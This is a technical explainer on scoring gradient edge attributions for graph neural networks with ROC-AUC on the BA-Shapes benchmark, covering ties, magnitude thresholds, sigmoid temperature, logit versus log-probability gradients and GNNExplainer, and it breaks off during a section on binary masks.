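# ROC-AUC scores for gradient explanations: the effect of signs, thresholds and sigmoid temperature

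## How explanations are scored against known important edges

An explanation method for a neural network gives each part of an input a score meant to reflect how much that part contributed to the network's output. When the input is a graph, the parts are often its edges, the links between pairs of nodes. For most real data, nobody knows which edges are important. Researchers therefore build artificial graphs around a planted pattern that determines the output, run the explanation method, and check whether it ranks the planted edges above the rest. They usually measure this ranking with ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

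Some explanation methods produce values between 0 and 1 by design. Gradients take much less computation, but they can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. Evaluators have processed them in several ways before scoring them.

### Graph neural networks and edge attributions

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph with a list of features for each node and computes a vector for every node, layer by layer. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes three computations in each layer. The network first computes a message for every edge from the current vectors of the edge's two nodes. For each node, it then combines the messages from the neighbours, for instance by adding them up. Finally, it updates the node's vector using the combined message and the node's vector from the previous layer. In node classification, the task that matters here, a last step turns each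 node's vector into one number per class, called the logit of that class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

Each layer carries information one edge further, so in a three-layer network, a node's prediction depends on the part of the graph within about three steps of it. Ying and colleagues call this part the node's computation graph. Edges far outside it cannot affect the prediction. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of around 739 edges in each node's computation graph for a three-layer network on the benchmark described below.

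An edge attribution gives each of these edges a score, and sorting the scores ranks the edges by their contribution to the output. Message passing treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and a method may score them differently, so the ranking needs a convention for handling the two scores. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes ranking each arc separately from adding the two scores and ranking the undirected edge once.

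### BA-Shapes and its planted houses

Studies throughout this literature use the BA-Shapes benchmark, which Ying and colleagues introduced. They start with a 300-node random graph built with the Barabási–Albert model, which adds nodes one at a time and tends to link each new node to nodes that already have many links. They then attach 80 "houses" to randomly selected nodes of this graph. Each house has five nodes and six edges, which form a square with a triangular roof. Finally, they add 0.1N random edges as noise, where N is the number of nodes.

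The finished graph has 700 nodes in four classes: the top of a house, the middle, the bottom, and nodes outside the houses. The nodes carry no informative features, so the network has to classify them from the graph's structure alone. When an evaluator explains the prediction for a house node, the edges of the house serve as ground-truth edges, and the other edges that enter the calculation are background edges. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same approach, converting the motifs into masks of important and unimportant edges and computing ROC-AUC between those masks and each method's scores. It leaves out SubgraphX, which returns a whole subgraph and so has no edge scores to rank.

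The house is called "ground truth" because the benchmark's makers used it to assign the classes, but a trained network may have found a shortcut. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer network on BA-Shapes and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions on different pieces of the graph. For the middle nodes, the average entropy was 0.96 with the house alone and 0.93 with the whole neighbourhood, so isolating the house did not make its predictions more certain. For the left-hand middle nodes, the square or the triangle alone also gave the correct class in nearly all cases, at similarly low entropy. An explanation method that correctly reported a network's reliance on the triangle could therefore score lower for ranking the rest of the house low.

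Researchers distinguish two kinds of evaluation. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) uses "plausibility" for agreement with the expected pattern and "fidelity" for agreement with the network's own behaviour, which evaluators test by keeping or removing parts of the graph. ROC-AUC computed against the house edges measures plausibility.

### Edge gradients and explanation masks

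An edge is either there or not, which would seem to leave nothing to differentiate. GNN software, however, commonly stores each edge with a numerical weight, normally 1, and accepts other positive values. Let F be the logit of the predicted class at the node under explanation, and let w(e) be the weight of edge e. The edge gradient is then

g(e) = ∂F / ∂w(e)

with the derivative taken at the actual graph. If g(e) is 0.3, raising the weight of that edge from 1 to 1.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. If g(e) is −0.3, the same change lowers it by about as much. The set of edge gradients for one prediction is a saliency map. Its attraction is speed: Wang and colleagues needed 0.01 seconds per node for it on BA-Shapes, against 0.70 seconds for GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues proposed.

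Many GNNs divide each message by a quantity that depends on how many edges the two nodes have, so changing one edge weight also rescales the messages on neighbouring edges. An evaluator can include that rescaling in the derivative, as Wang and colleagues do in their definition, or hold it fixed and differentiate only with respect to the message on the edge itself. Di Mauro and colleagues show that attributions built on the two versions can rank the same edges differently, so two published "gradient" scores may differ even before post-processing.

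GNNExplainer learns its scores by optimisation. It multiplies the weight of each edge e by σ(m(e)), where m(e) is an adjustable number and σ(x) = 1/(1+exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then adjusts the numbers m(e) to preserve the network's prediction on the masked graph, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. The final values σ(m(e)) are the explanation mask.

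Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced a later method, PGExplainer, in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. It trains a second neural network to predict the probability that each edge belongs to the explanation. Its outputs, like those of GNNExplainer, already lie between 0 and 1, which is probably a major reason evaluators wanted gradients in the same range.

### ROC-AUC as a count of pairs

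The ROC curve is drawn by lowering a cut-off through the scores and plotting, at each position, the share of ground-truth edges above the cut-off against the share of background edges above it. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the area under the curve to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

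For edges, the calculation compares every ground-truth edge with every background edge. The pair counts 1 if the ground-truth edge has the higher score (a win), one half if the two scores are exactly equal (a tie), and 0 if the background edge is higher (a loss). With P ground-truth edges and B background edges there are P × B pairs, and

ROC-AUC = (number of wins + ½ × number of ties) / (P × B)

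Suppose an explainer gives two ground-truth edges the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three background edges the scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The six comparisons come out as follows.

| | Background 0.6 | Background 0.4 | Background 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ground truth 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The total is 4.5 out of 6, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.75. If the edge that scored 0.6 had scored 0.8 or 0.41 instead, nothing in the table would have changed. But if it had scored exactly 0.4, a loss would have become a tie, and the ROC-AUC would have risen to 5/6, or about 0.83.

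Ties are rare when scores are finely graded but more common when they are coarse. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale. Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs, of which 310 are ties. Each tie counts as half a point, so ties contribute 155 of the 2,642 points behind the final area of 0.893.

An explainer gets a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 if its scores are unrelated to which edges are ground truth. If it gives every edge the same score, all pairs tie and each counts one half. If it assigns scores at random, a ground-truth edge ranks above the other edge in its pair about as often as below it, so the average is again about 0.5. An explainer whose scores follow a definite pattern can also get 0.5. For example, if it ranks half of the ground-truth edges at the very top and half at the very bottom, the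 correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs balance out.

When ROC-AUC is below 0.5, ground-truth edges tend to score below background edges, and at 0 every background edge scores above every ground-truth edge. An explainer with a ROC-AUC of 0 still separates the two groups perfectly, and reversing the sign of all its scores would correct the order, because this turns a ROC-AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*. Values well below 0.5 occur in practice. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), which ranked nodes, tested *Integrated Gradients*, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. The method scored 0.88 on one synthetic task and 0.22 on another, where planted nodes scored below background nodes in most comparisons.

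### From a gradient to a published score

Between the raw gradient and the number in a results table lie several steps. For one explained node, with a magnitude threshold t and a sigmoid temperature T, the full chain is:

1. Compute the edge gradient g(e) for every candidate edge.
2. Take the absolute value |g(e)|, which discards the sign.
3. Set the result to zero if it lies below t, and otherwise leave it as it is. Call the outcome h(e).
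4. Apply the sigmoid with temperature T, which gives s(e) = 1/(1+exp(−h(e)/T)).
5. Compute ROC-AUC from the values s(e) and the ground-truth labels.
6. Combine the results over all explained nodes.

With a threshold of t = 0.001 and a sigmoid temperature of T = 1, an edge with a gradient of −0.002 has an absolute value of 0.002, which passes the threshold and gives a sigmoid output of about 0.5005. An edge with a gradient of 0.0004 falls below the threshold, so it is set to zero and the sigmoid output is exactly 0.5. These outputs are not probability estimates, although they look like probabilities.

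By Wang and colleagues' account, Ying and colleagues took absolute values and applied the sigmoid with the temperature T fixed at 1. Wang and colleagues added the threshold and varied T. Longa and colleagues use different steps. They convert edge scores into node scores by averaging over the edges that meet at each node, drop any explanation whose largest and smallest values differ by less than 0.001, and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. They then compute a separate ROC-AUC for each explained node or graph and average the results. The alternative is to pool the edges of all explained nodes and compute ROC-AUC once, which also compares edges that belong to different predictions.

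None of this processing is necessary to obtain a score. Wang and colleagues computed their ROC-AUC values for GNNExplainer with *roc_auc_score* from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, which accepts raw decision values as well as probabilities. In one example in its documentation, a classifier's probabilities and its unprocessed decision values both give 0.99. ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking of the values, not on the values themselves, which Himmelhuber and colleagues consider a weakness. For scoring gradients, this property looks convenient, because their lack of a fixed scale should not matter.

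Yet Wang and colleagues reported that varying the threshold and temperature for saliency maps on BA-Shapes produced ROC-AUC scores from 0.5, which is chance level, to 1.0, a perfect ranking of the house edges. They called this the "entire possible range", though ROC-AUC can go as low as 0. The sigmoid gives a larger output for a larger input at any temperature, so in exact arithmetic it cannot change how any two edges compare. The variation must have come from ties, rounding in the computer, or information lost in an earlier step.

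## Why a gradient is not a probability

Ying and colleagues computed their scores by classifying each candidate edge as important or unimportant, using the explainer's importance weights as "prediction scores". Wang and colleagues, who later reproduced the calculation, called the same numbers "probability scores". A prediction score only has to be higher for edges that are more likely to be important, but a probability also has to be an accurate estimate of how likely each edge is to be important. A gradient is not such an estimate, with or without a sigmoid.

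### What a probability of importance would need

A probability lies between 0 and 1 and refers to an event that either holds for an edge or does not, such as "this edge belongs to the house around the explained node" or "removing this edge would change the predicted class". An edge can satisfy one but not the other, for example when a network recognises a house node from the triangle alone. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that the event should hold for about 80% of all the edges to which an explainer gives 0.8.

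A high ROC-AUC is no evidence that scores are probabilities, because scores can rank edges well without being calibrated, or be calibrated without ranking them well. Suppose a node has 739 candidate edges, the average Wang and colleagues counted on BA-Shapes, and six of them form its house. An explainer that gives every edge 6/739, or about 0.008, is perfectly calibrated but has a ROC-AUC of 0.5. An explainer that gives the six house edges 0.52 and the other 733 edges 0.51 has a ROC-AUC of 1, but its scores are far too high for nearly every edge.

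An edge gradient can take any value, such as −4, 0.00001 or 12. It is a rate of change, measured in logits per unit of edge weight. It does not refer to any event, so there is no frequency to compare it with.

Gradients are easy to rescale to between 0 and 1. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) replaces negative edge gradients with zero and divides the rest by the largest one. As long as a node has at least one positive gradient, its top edge then scores exactly 1, whether its gradient was 5 or 0.00005. A score of 1 shows that the edge has the largest gradient for that node, but it doesn't measure certainty.

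### Sign and scale

The sign of an edge gradient shows whether slightly strengthening the edge raises or lowers the output. The same is true for other kinds of input. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) explains a network that finds blood vessels in 3D scans. In that network, a positive gradient at a point in the scan pushes the prediction towards "vessel" and a negative one pushes it towards "background".

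An experiment in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows why the sign matters for any notion of importance. The network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. When it predicts red, edges from red neighbours have positive gradients, those from blue neighbours have negative ones, and those from grey neighbours have gradients close to zero. A blue neighbour's edge affects the prediction but does not support it, so whether the edge is "important" depends on which of these two events is meant. Wang and colleagues considered the mapping from gradients to probabilities "not well-justified" because it discards this distinction. Taking the absolute value amounts to choosing "affects the prediction", and that choice can change the ROC-AUC.

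The gradient's sign also describes only the effect of small changes around the edge's current weight of 1. Removing an edge takes its weight all the way to 0, and the output may not change linearly over that range. Wang and colleagues show that a graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN, is generally not even locally linear in its edge weights if it has more than one convolution layer. Removing an edge with a positive gradient may therefore raise the output.

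The size of a gradient depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 makes the network more confident but leaves every predicted class unchanged, and it multiplies every edge gradient by 10. An edge with a gradient of 0.03 then has a gradient of 0.3, and its sigmoid output at T = 1 rises from about 0.507 to 0.574. With a factor of 100, the output reaches 0.95. Changing the unit of edge weight also rescales the gradients, without altering the network's behaviour. If a weight of 0.1 in the new unit stands for the old weight of 1, every gradient is ten times as large, but the probability that an edge is important should stay the same.

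### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

Evaluators also take gradients of different outputs. Wang and colleagues used the logit of the predicted class. They found that the gradient baseline in the published code for GNNExplainer used the negative log-probability of the class instead. That code then takes absolute values, so the minus sign has no effect, but the choice between logit and log-probability can affect the result.

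With two classes and a single logit z, the network's probability for the predicted class is p = 1/(1+exp(−z)). The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so the chain rule gives, for every edge e,

∂ log p / ∂w(e) = (1 − p) × ∂z / ∂w(e)

The derivative of p itself has an extra factor of p. For an edge with a logit gradient of 0.3, the three gradients are as follows.

| Probability p | Gradient of z | Gradient of log p | Gradient of p |
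|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The gradient of log p shrinks as the network becomes more confident, even though the edge affects the logit exactly as much as before. In the last row, the log-probability gradient is below the threshold of 0.001 that Wang and colleagues applied to logit gradients, so the same threshold would set it to zero. Very small gradients are also the most exposed to rounding in the sigmoid. The factor 1 − p is the same for all edges of a single node, so it cannot change their order. But it differs between nodes, so it can change the order when an evaluator pools edges from several nodes.

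Research on language models suggests how much the factor 1 − p can matter. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace a model's answers back to the training documents that taught it the facts. They computed the gradient of the log-probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averaged over the document. Because of the factor 1 − p, confidently predicted tokens counted for little in this average. Switching to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), whose gradient lacks the factor, raised the share of correct documents recovered in one test from 0.01 to 0.35 with no other change. Their gradients are with respect to model parameters rather than edges, but pooling edges from several nodes mixes levels of confidence in the same way.

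With more than two classes, the other logits enter as well. The usual last step, softmax, makes the probability of class c equal to exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k. Differentiating its logarithm gives

∂ log p_c / ∂w(e) = ∂z_c / ∂w(e) − Σ_k p_k × ∂z_k / ∂w(e)

The second term is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. As *ECSEL* (2026) states for input features, strengthening a feature makes a class more probable only if that class's logit gradient is above this average.

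Ranking edges by the gradient of the log-probability instead of the logit can reverse their order. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.7 and the only other class has 0.3. Strengthening edge A raises the logit of the predicted class at a rate of 0.5 and that of the other class at a rate of 0.6. For edge B, the rates are 0.2 and −0.1. A therefore ranks first by the logit gradient of the predicted class. The log-probability gradients are −0.03 for A and 0.09 for B, so B ranks first and A counts as evidence against the class. Taking absolute values does not restore the original order.

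Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that logit gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing any probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. On BA-Shapes, for example, adding five times the weight of a background edge to all four logits would give the same probabilities for every graph. But it would raise that edge's logit gradient by 5, which could put the edge at the top of the ranking.

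Trained networks do not normally contain such an arbitrary term, and their logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's logits also come to model the distribution of the data, and their experiments on image classifiers support the idea. A sensible-looking logit gradient may therefore partly reflect what the data look like, not only how the network tells classes apart.

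*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposed correcting the target class's logit gradient by subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' gradients. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated one of Wang and Wang's experiments on nine image classifiers. Small changes to the image that followed the plain logit gradient increased the logit, while changes that followed the corrected gradient increased the class's probability and the network's accuracy.

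Rankings can also differ considerably. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used Integrated Gradients to explain the same tokens through their logits and log-probabilities. Over 120 questions, the two rankings of the prompt's tokens had an average rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings for probability and log-probability agreed even less, with an average correlation of 0.47. They can differ because p changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. With an ordinary gradient at one point, p and log p always give the same ranking.

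In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour gradients taken after softmax, because an input that raises all logits equally has no effect on the prediction and should get no credit. They make an exception for methods that suffer when gradients vanish at high confidence. Dividing the log-probability gradient by 1 − p gives the log-odds gradient, which ignores shifts common to all logits and does not shrink merely because the network is confident. This is the same corrected gradient that Wang and Wang proposed. It is still a rate of change and no closer to being a probability of importance.

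### The floor at 0.5

Applied to the absolute value of a gradient g, the sigmoid gives

s = 1/(1+exp(−|g|/T))

Since |g|/T is never negative, exp(−|g|/T) is at most 1, so s is at least 0.5 at any temperature. At T = 1, a gradient of 0.01 gives s = 0.5025, and |g| must reach about 2.2 for s to reach 0.9.

If these outputs were probabilities, every edge would have at least a 50% chance of being important, and any edge with a nonzero gradient would have more than that. Even an edge too far away to affect the prediction gets 0.5. The sum of the outputs would be the expected number of important edges, which for 739 candidate edges is at least 369.5, while a house has six edges. Wang and colleagues turned GNNExplainer's masks into subgraphs by dropping edges with values below 0.5, because they read the sigmoid as a prediction of whether to keep an edge. The same rule would not drop any edges if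 applied to processed gradients.

The sigmoid produces a probability when its input is the log-odds of an event. Training a two-class network adjusts its logit to act as the log-odds of the class label, but nothing adjusts a gradient to be the log-odds that an edge is important. A gradient of zero means that a small change in the edge has no effect, yet the sigmoid maps it to 0.5, which as a probability would mean an even chance that the edge is important.

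An evaluator could convert gradients to probabilities by fitting two numbers, a and b, on edges with known labels, so that 1/(1+exp(−(a|g|+b))) matched the observed frequency of important edges. If six edges in 739 are important, the log-odds that a random edge is important are about −4.8, so b would probably have to be strongly negative, whereas it is 0 in the usual formula. The fitted values would hold only for similar graphs, because the share of important edges varies between benchmarks.

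### Whether mask values are probabilities

GNNExplainer's mask values can more reasonably be called probabilities than gradients can. Ying and colleagues start from a random subgraph that contains each edge independently with some probability, and look for the probabilities that minimize uncertainty about the network's prediction. Each mask value then represents the probability that its edge is in the subgraph, so it lies between 0 and 1 and refers to a specific event.

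However, the event belongs to a distribution that the method itself constructs. Computing the average uncertainty over all possible subgraphs would take too long, so Ying and colleagues feed the network a single graph with each edge weighted by its probability. The justification for this replacement assumes that the objective is convex, meaning roughly that it curves upwards everywhere. They acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for neural networks and rely on the observation that the method often finds good explanations anyway.

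The final mask values are optimised weights that lie in the same range as probabilities, but they also depend on settings unrelated to frequencies. Besides the size penalty, GNNExplainer uses a penalty that pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, and strengthening it can turn a 0.8 into a 0.99 without any new evidence about the edge. The method never compares its values with how often edges turn out to be important. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes mask values as importance scores, from which an explainer keeps the k highest.

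### How GNNExplainer follows the sign of the gradient

He and colleagues concluded that, under certain conditions, the mask this optimisation produces records little more than the sign of each edge gradient.

The first proposition concerns a binary GNN classifier with a single linear layer that adds up neighbours' messages. The logit is a sum with one term per edge, and each term equals that edge's gradient. Keeping an edge therefore makes the predicted class more probable if its gradient is positive and less probable if it is negative. The best subgraph for GNNExplainer's objective, before any penalties, contains exactly the edges with positive gradients.

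The second proposition allows more layers but needs a stronger condition. It applies to one edge whose weight varies from 0 to 1 while the rest of the mask stays fixed. If the gradient of the predicted class's logit is positive at every weight in between, the objective is best at a weight of 1. If it is negative throughout, the best weight is 0. This is because the logit then only rises or only falls as the weight increases, and the log-probability moves in the same direction. The size of the gradient does not affect the best weight, so edges with gradients of 0.01 and 3 both have a best weight of 1.

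In the analysis by He and colleagues, the penalties change this only slightly. The size penalty lowers every weight at a constant rate α, so an edge's weight moves towards 1 only if increasing it improves the objective at a rate greater than α. The penalty that favours values near 0 or 1 has no effect at 0.5, which is roughly the average starting weight. After the first step, it pushes each weight further in the direction it has already moved.

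To test the idea, He and colleagues built a deliberately crude explainer called Positive Gradients, which scores an edge 1 if its gradient is above a small cut-off and 0 otherwise. They compared its output with GNNExplainer's masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

| Task | Network | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| More red or more blue neighbours | 1 layer, linear | 0.9979 |
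| The same with red, blue and green | not specified separately | 0.9977 |
| Distance from the nearest infected node | 4 layers, nonlinear | 0.8472 |

In the red-and-blue task, the cut-off was 0.001, equal to the size penalty, because the penalty drives edges from grey neighbours to zero. Elsewhere the cut-off was 0. For one node in Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, the similarity was 0.9570.

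The infection result is weaker evidence than it may look, because lists without negative numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. For example, random values between 0 and 1 score about 0.87 on average against a long list of ones. The more edges have positive gradients, the weaker the evidence from a value of 0.85. The near-perfect agreement in the colour tasks is much harder to explain by chance, but the two-class version comes very close to meeting the conditions of the first proposition.

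A further experiment supports the explanation more directly. GNNExplainer gives values near zero both to edges that count against a prediction and to edges that have no effect, so its mask does not distinguish between them. He and colleagues ran it again on the red-and-blue task with the opposite class as its target, and it kept the edges that had counted against the original prediction. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave signed scores with an average similarity of 0.9741 to the raw edge gradients.

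He and colleagues also checked how often the second proposition's condition holds on real datasets, by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording whether its gradient changed sign. Only a small percentage of edge gradients changed sign in networks that classified nodes, but almost all did in networks that classified whole graphs. The proposition is therefore much more reliable for node classification, the task in BA-Shapes, although they did not test BA-Shapes itself. Their theory also covers changes to only one edge at a time, so it can miss cases where two edges matter only together.

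If GNNExplainer behaves the same way there, the usual processing puts gradients in the same range as a mask but makes them less like one. For an edge whose gradient stays near −0.3 as its weight varies, GNNExplainer's objective favours a mask value of 0. Taking the absolute value and then applying the sigmoid gives that edge 0.574 at T = 1, the same as an edge with a gradient of 0.3.

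## Which transformations can change ROC-AUC

A processing step can change ROC-AUC only by changing the outcome of at least one comparison between a ground-truth edge and a background edge.

### Strictly increasing transformations

Let f be a strictly increasing transformation that an evaluator applies to the score of every candidate edge. Take any ground-truth edge with score x and any background edge with score y. Because f is strictly increasing, f(x) is greater than, equal to or less than f(y) exactly when x is greater than, equal to or less than y. Each pair therefore remains a win, tie or loss as before, so the numbers of wins and ties stay the same, and so does the ROC-AUC.

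Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, list this invariance among the key properties of ROC analysis. It applies to both the ROC curve and the area under it.

The result also follows from a formula that uses only ranks. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) expresses ROC-AUC as a rescaled mean rank, which is equivalent to the following. Number the edges from 1 for the lowest score upwards, and let R be the sum of the ranks of the P ground-truth edges. With B background edges,

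ROC-AUC = (R − P(P + 1)/2) / (P × B)

Edges with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. The formula depends on the scores only through their ranks, so a transformation that preserves the ranks does not change ROC-AUC.

The sigmoid 1/(1+exp(−x/T)) is strictly increasing at every temperature T above zero, because a larger x makes exp(−x/T) smaller, which shrinks the denominator and raises the output. For example, absolute gradients of 0.02 and 0.03 give about 0.5050 and 0.5075 at T = 1, 0.881 and 0.953 at T = 0.01, and 0.500050 and 0.500075 at T = 100. The gap between the outputs varies with T, but the larger gradient always has the larger output. Because the order stays the same, no sigmoid temperature can change ROC-AUC in exact arithmetic, although a computer may round two nearby outputs to the same number.

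Multiplying all gradients by a positive constant also leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, as does fitting a sigmoid with an adjustable slope and offset to labelled edges, provided the fitted slope is positive. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* recommends the sigmoid to users who want to recalibrate a classifier without changing its ROC-AUC.

The proof requires the same function for every edge, and software can break this condition without the evaluator noticing. According to Lightning AI's *AUROC*, the documentation for a TorchMetrics metric, the metric applies a sigmoid whenever its input contains a value outside 0 to 1. Suppose an evaluator passes in the absolute gradients of one node at a time and pools all the edges. If the largest gradient at node A is 0.9, A's edges keep their raw values. If node B has an edge with a gradient of 1.2, all of B's edges go through the sigmoid, which raises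 even a gradient of zero to 0.5. An edge with no effect on B's prediction would then outrank an edge with a gradient of 0.4 at A.

### Weakly increasing transformations and their bounds

A weakly increasing transformation f never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make different scores equal. If x > y, then f(x) ≥ f(y). Wins and losses can therefore become ties, but never each other. Existing ties remain ties.

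Each win that becomes a tie takes half a point off the total, and each loss that becomes a tie adds half a point. If a transformation turns *a* wins and *b* losses into ties, a ROC-AUC of A becomes

A′ = A + (b − a) / (2 × P × B)

The largest possible drop occurs when every win becomes a tie and every loss stays a loss. Wins make up at most a share A of all pairs, so the drop is at most A/2. The largest possible rise occurs when every loss becomes a tie and every win stays a win. Losses make up at most a share 1 − A, so the rise is at most (1 − A)/2. Therefore

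A/2 ≤ A′ ≤ (1 + A)/2

A score of 0.88 can fall no lower than 0.44 and rise no higher than 0.94.

A magnitude threshold can reach both limits. Suppose 22 of 25 ground-truth edges score above all background edges and the other three score below them all. The ROC-AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. A threshold just above the highest background edge sets the background edges and the three low ground-truth edges to zero, so every loss becomes a tie and the ROC-AUC rises to 0.94. For the lower limit, suppose three of 25 background edges score above every ground-truth edge and the other 22 score below them all. The ROC-AUC is again 0.88. A threshold just above the highest ground-truth edge turns every win into a tie but leaves the three high background edges above all the ground-truth edges, so the ROC-AUC falls to 0.44.

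The bounds also hold for a sequence of weakly increasing steps, because it never reverses an ordering. They hold for an average of per-node scores, since each node's score satisfies them. They do not hold for the absolute value, which is not an increasing function and ranks −0.3 above 0.1. In the usual processing, A is therefore the ROC-AUC of the absolute gradients, not the signed gradients.

The bounds also imply that if the processed score is A′, the original score was at least 2A′ − 1, so a processed score of 1 requires an original score of 1. Wang and colleagues reported scores from 0.5 to 1.0. Creating ties can lower a perfect score to 0.5, so it could explain the bottom of that range but not the top. If the steps after the absolute value were weakly increasing, the absolute gradients must already have ranked the house edges perfectly to produce the 1.0, or almost perfectly if that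 figure is rounded.

### The magnitude threshold

Edges at or above a magnitude threshold t keep their values, so they stay in the same order and still rank above all the zeroed edges. Only pairs in which both edges lie below t can change, and all of these become ties.

This gives an exact formula for the effect. Let p and q be the numbers of ground-truth and background edges below t, and let A_low be the ROC-AUC of those edges on their own. Then

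A′ − A = (p × q)/(P × B) × (½ − A_low)

The threshold lowers the score if the small gradients ranked edges better than chance, and raises it if they ranked them worse. If only background edges lie below t, p is zero and the score stays the same, however many edges the threshold removes.

In this example, three ground-truth edges have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four background edges have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Without a threshold, the ground-truth edges score higher than four, three and two background edges respectively. That is nine of the 12 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Any threshold up to 0.2 leaves this unchanged, because it can remove only the two lowest background edges. Higher thresholds have the following effects.

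| Threshold | Further edges set to zero | Points out of 12 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | Ground truth 0.2; background 0.1 and 0.05 | 8 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | Background 0.3 | 8.5 | 0.708 |
| 0.65 | Ground truth 0.6 | 7 | 0.583 |
| 0.8 | Background 0.7 | 8 | 0.667 |
| 0.95 | Ground truth 0.9 | 6 | 0.500 |

The score falls and rises repeatedly as the threshold increases. When the threshold passes a ground-truth edge, that edge loses half a point for every background edge already at zero, because it now ties with edges it ranked above. For instance, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 sets the ground-truth edge at 0.6 to zero, and it loses half a point against each of three background edges. When the threshold passes a background edge, every ground-truth edge already at zero gains half a point. Testing two or three thresholds therefore reveals little about the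 scores in between. Once the threshold exceeds every gradient, all pairs tie and the score is 0.5.

In this example, every threshold above 0.2 lowers the ROC-AUC, but thresholds can also raise it. Suppose the ground-truth edges score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the background edges score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. The ground-truth edge scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.778. A threshold of 0.5 sets the ground-truth edge at 0.1 and all three background edges to zero. That ground-truth edge previously scored higher than one background edge, which contributed one point. It now ties with all three, and each tie counts as half a point, so it contributes 1.5. The total rises to 7.5 out of nine, or 0.833.

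Thresholding has not made the explainer any better at finding the weak ground-truth edge. It has replaced a worse-than-chance ordering of the weak edges with ties, which ROC-AUC treats as if they were "resolved at random" (Gneiting and Walz). This may be reasonable if gradients that small are mostly numerical noise, but the evaluator needs a reason for the cut-off that does not depend on the labels. Choosing the threshold that gives the best ROC-AUC uses the ground truth to decide which part of the ranking to discard.

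Isotonic regression is an extreme case of this. This calibration method fits a weakly increasing step function to labelled data, and according to the scikit-learn documentation, it can change ROC-AUC by introducing ties. If an evaluator fits it to the six edges in the last example, it gives the same value to the ground-truth edge at 0.1 and the background edges at 0.2 and 0.3, because the ground-truth edge scored below the other two. The background edge at 0.05 stays below all three. Both losses become ties and every win remains a win, so the ROC-AUC rises from 0.778 to 0.889. This is the upper limit of (1 + A)/2, and it results from fitting and scoring on the same labels.

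In a graph like BA-Shapes, how much a threshold changes ROC-AUC depends on a few edges. With six house edges and 733 background edges, there are 4,398 pairs, and each house edge is in one sixth of them. Suppose a threshold sets 700 background edges and one house edge to zero, and the house edge had ranked above 600 of those 700. It had 600 points from these comparisons and now has 350, because each tie counts as half a point, so the ROC-AUC falls by 250/4,398, or about 0.057. If the threshold had set the same 700 background edges to zero but no house edge, the score would not have changed. Moving a single house edge into the tied group can change the score by at most 1/12, or about 0.083.

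### Binary masks

A magnitude threshold keeps the order of the edges above it. Some explainers and evaluators discard that order too, by scoring every selected edge 1 and every other edge 0. The ROC-AUC then depends only on the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of ground-truth edges selected, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of background edges selected.

A ground-truth edge wins a comparison if the mask includes it and leaves out the background edge, which happens in a share TPR × (1 − FPR) of pairs. The two edges tie if the mask includes both or neither, which happens in a share TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). Adding the wins to half the ties gives

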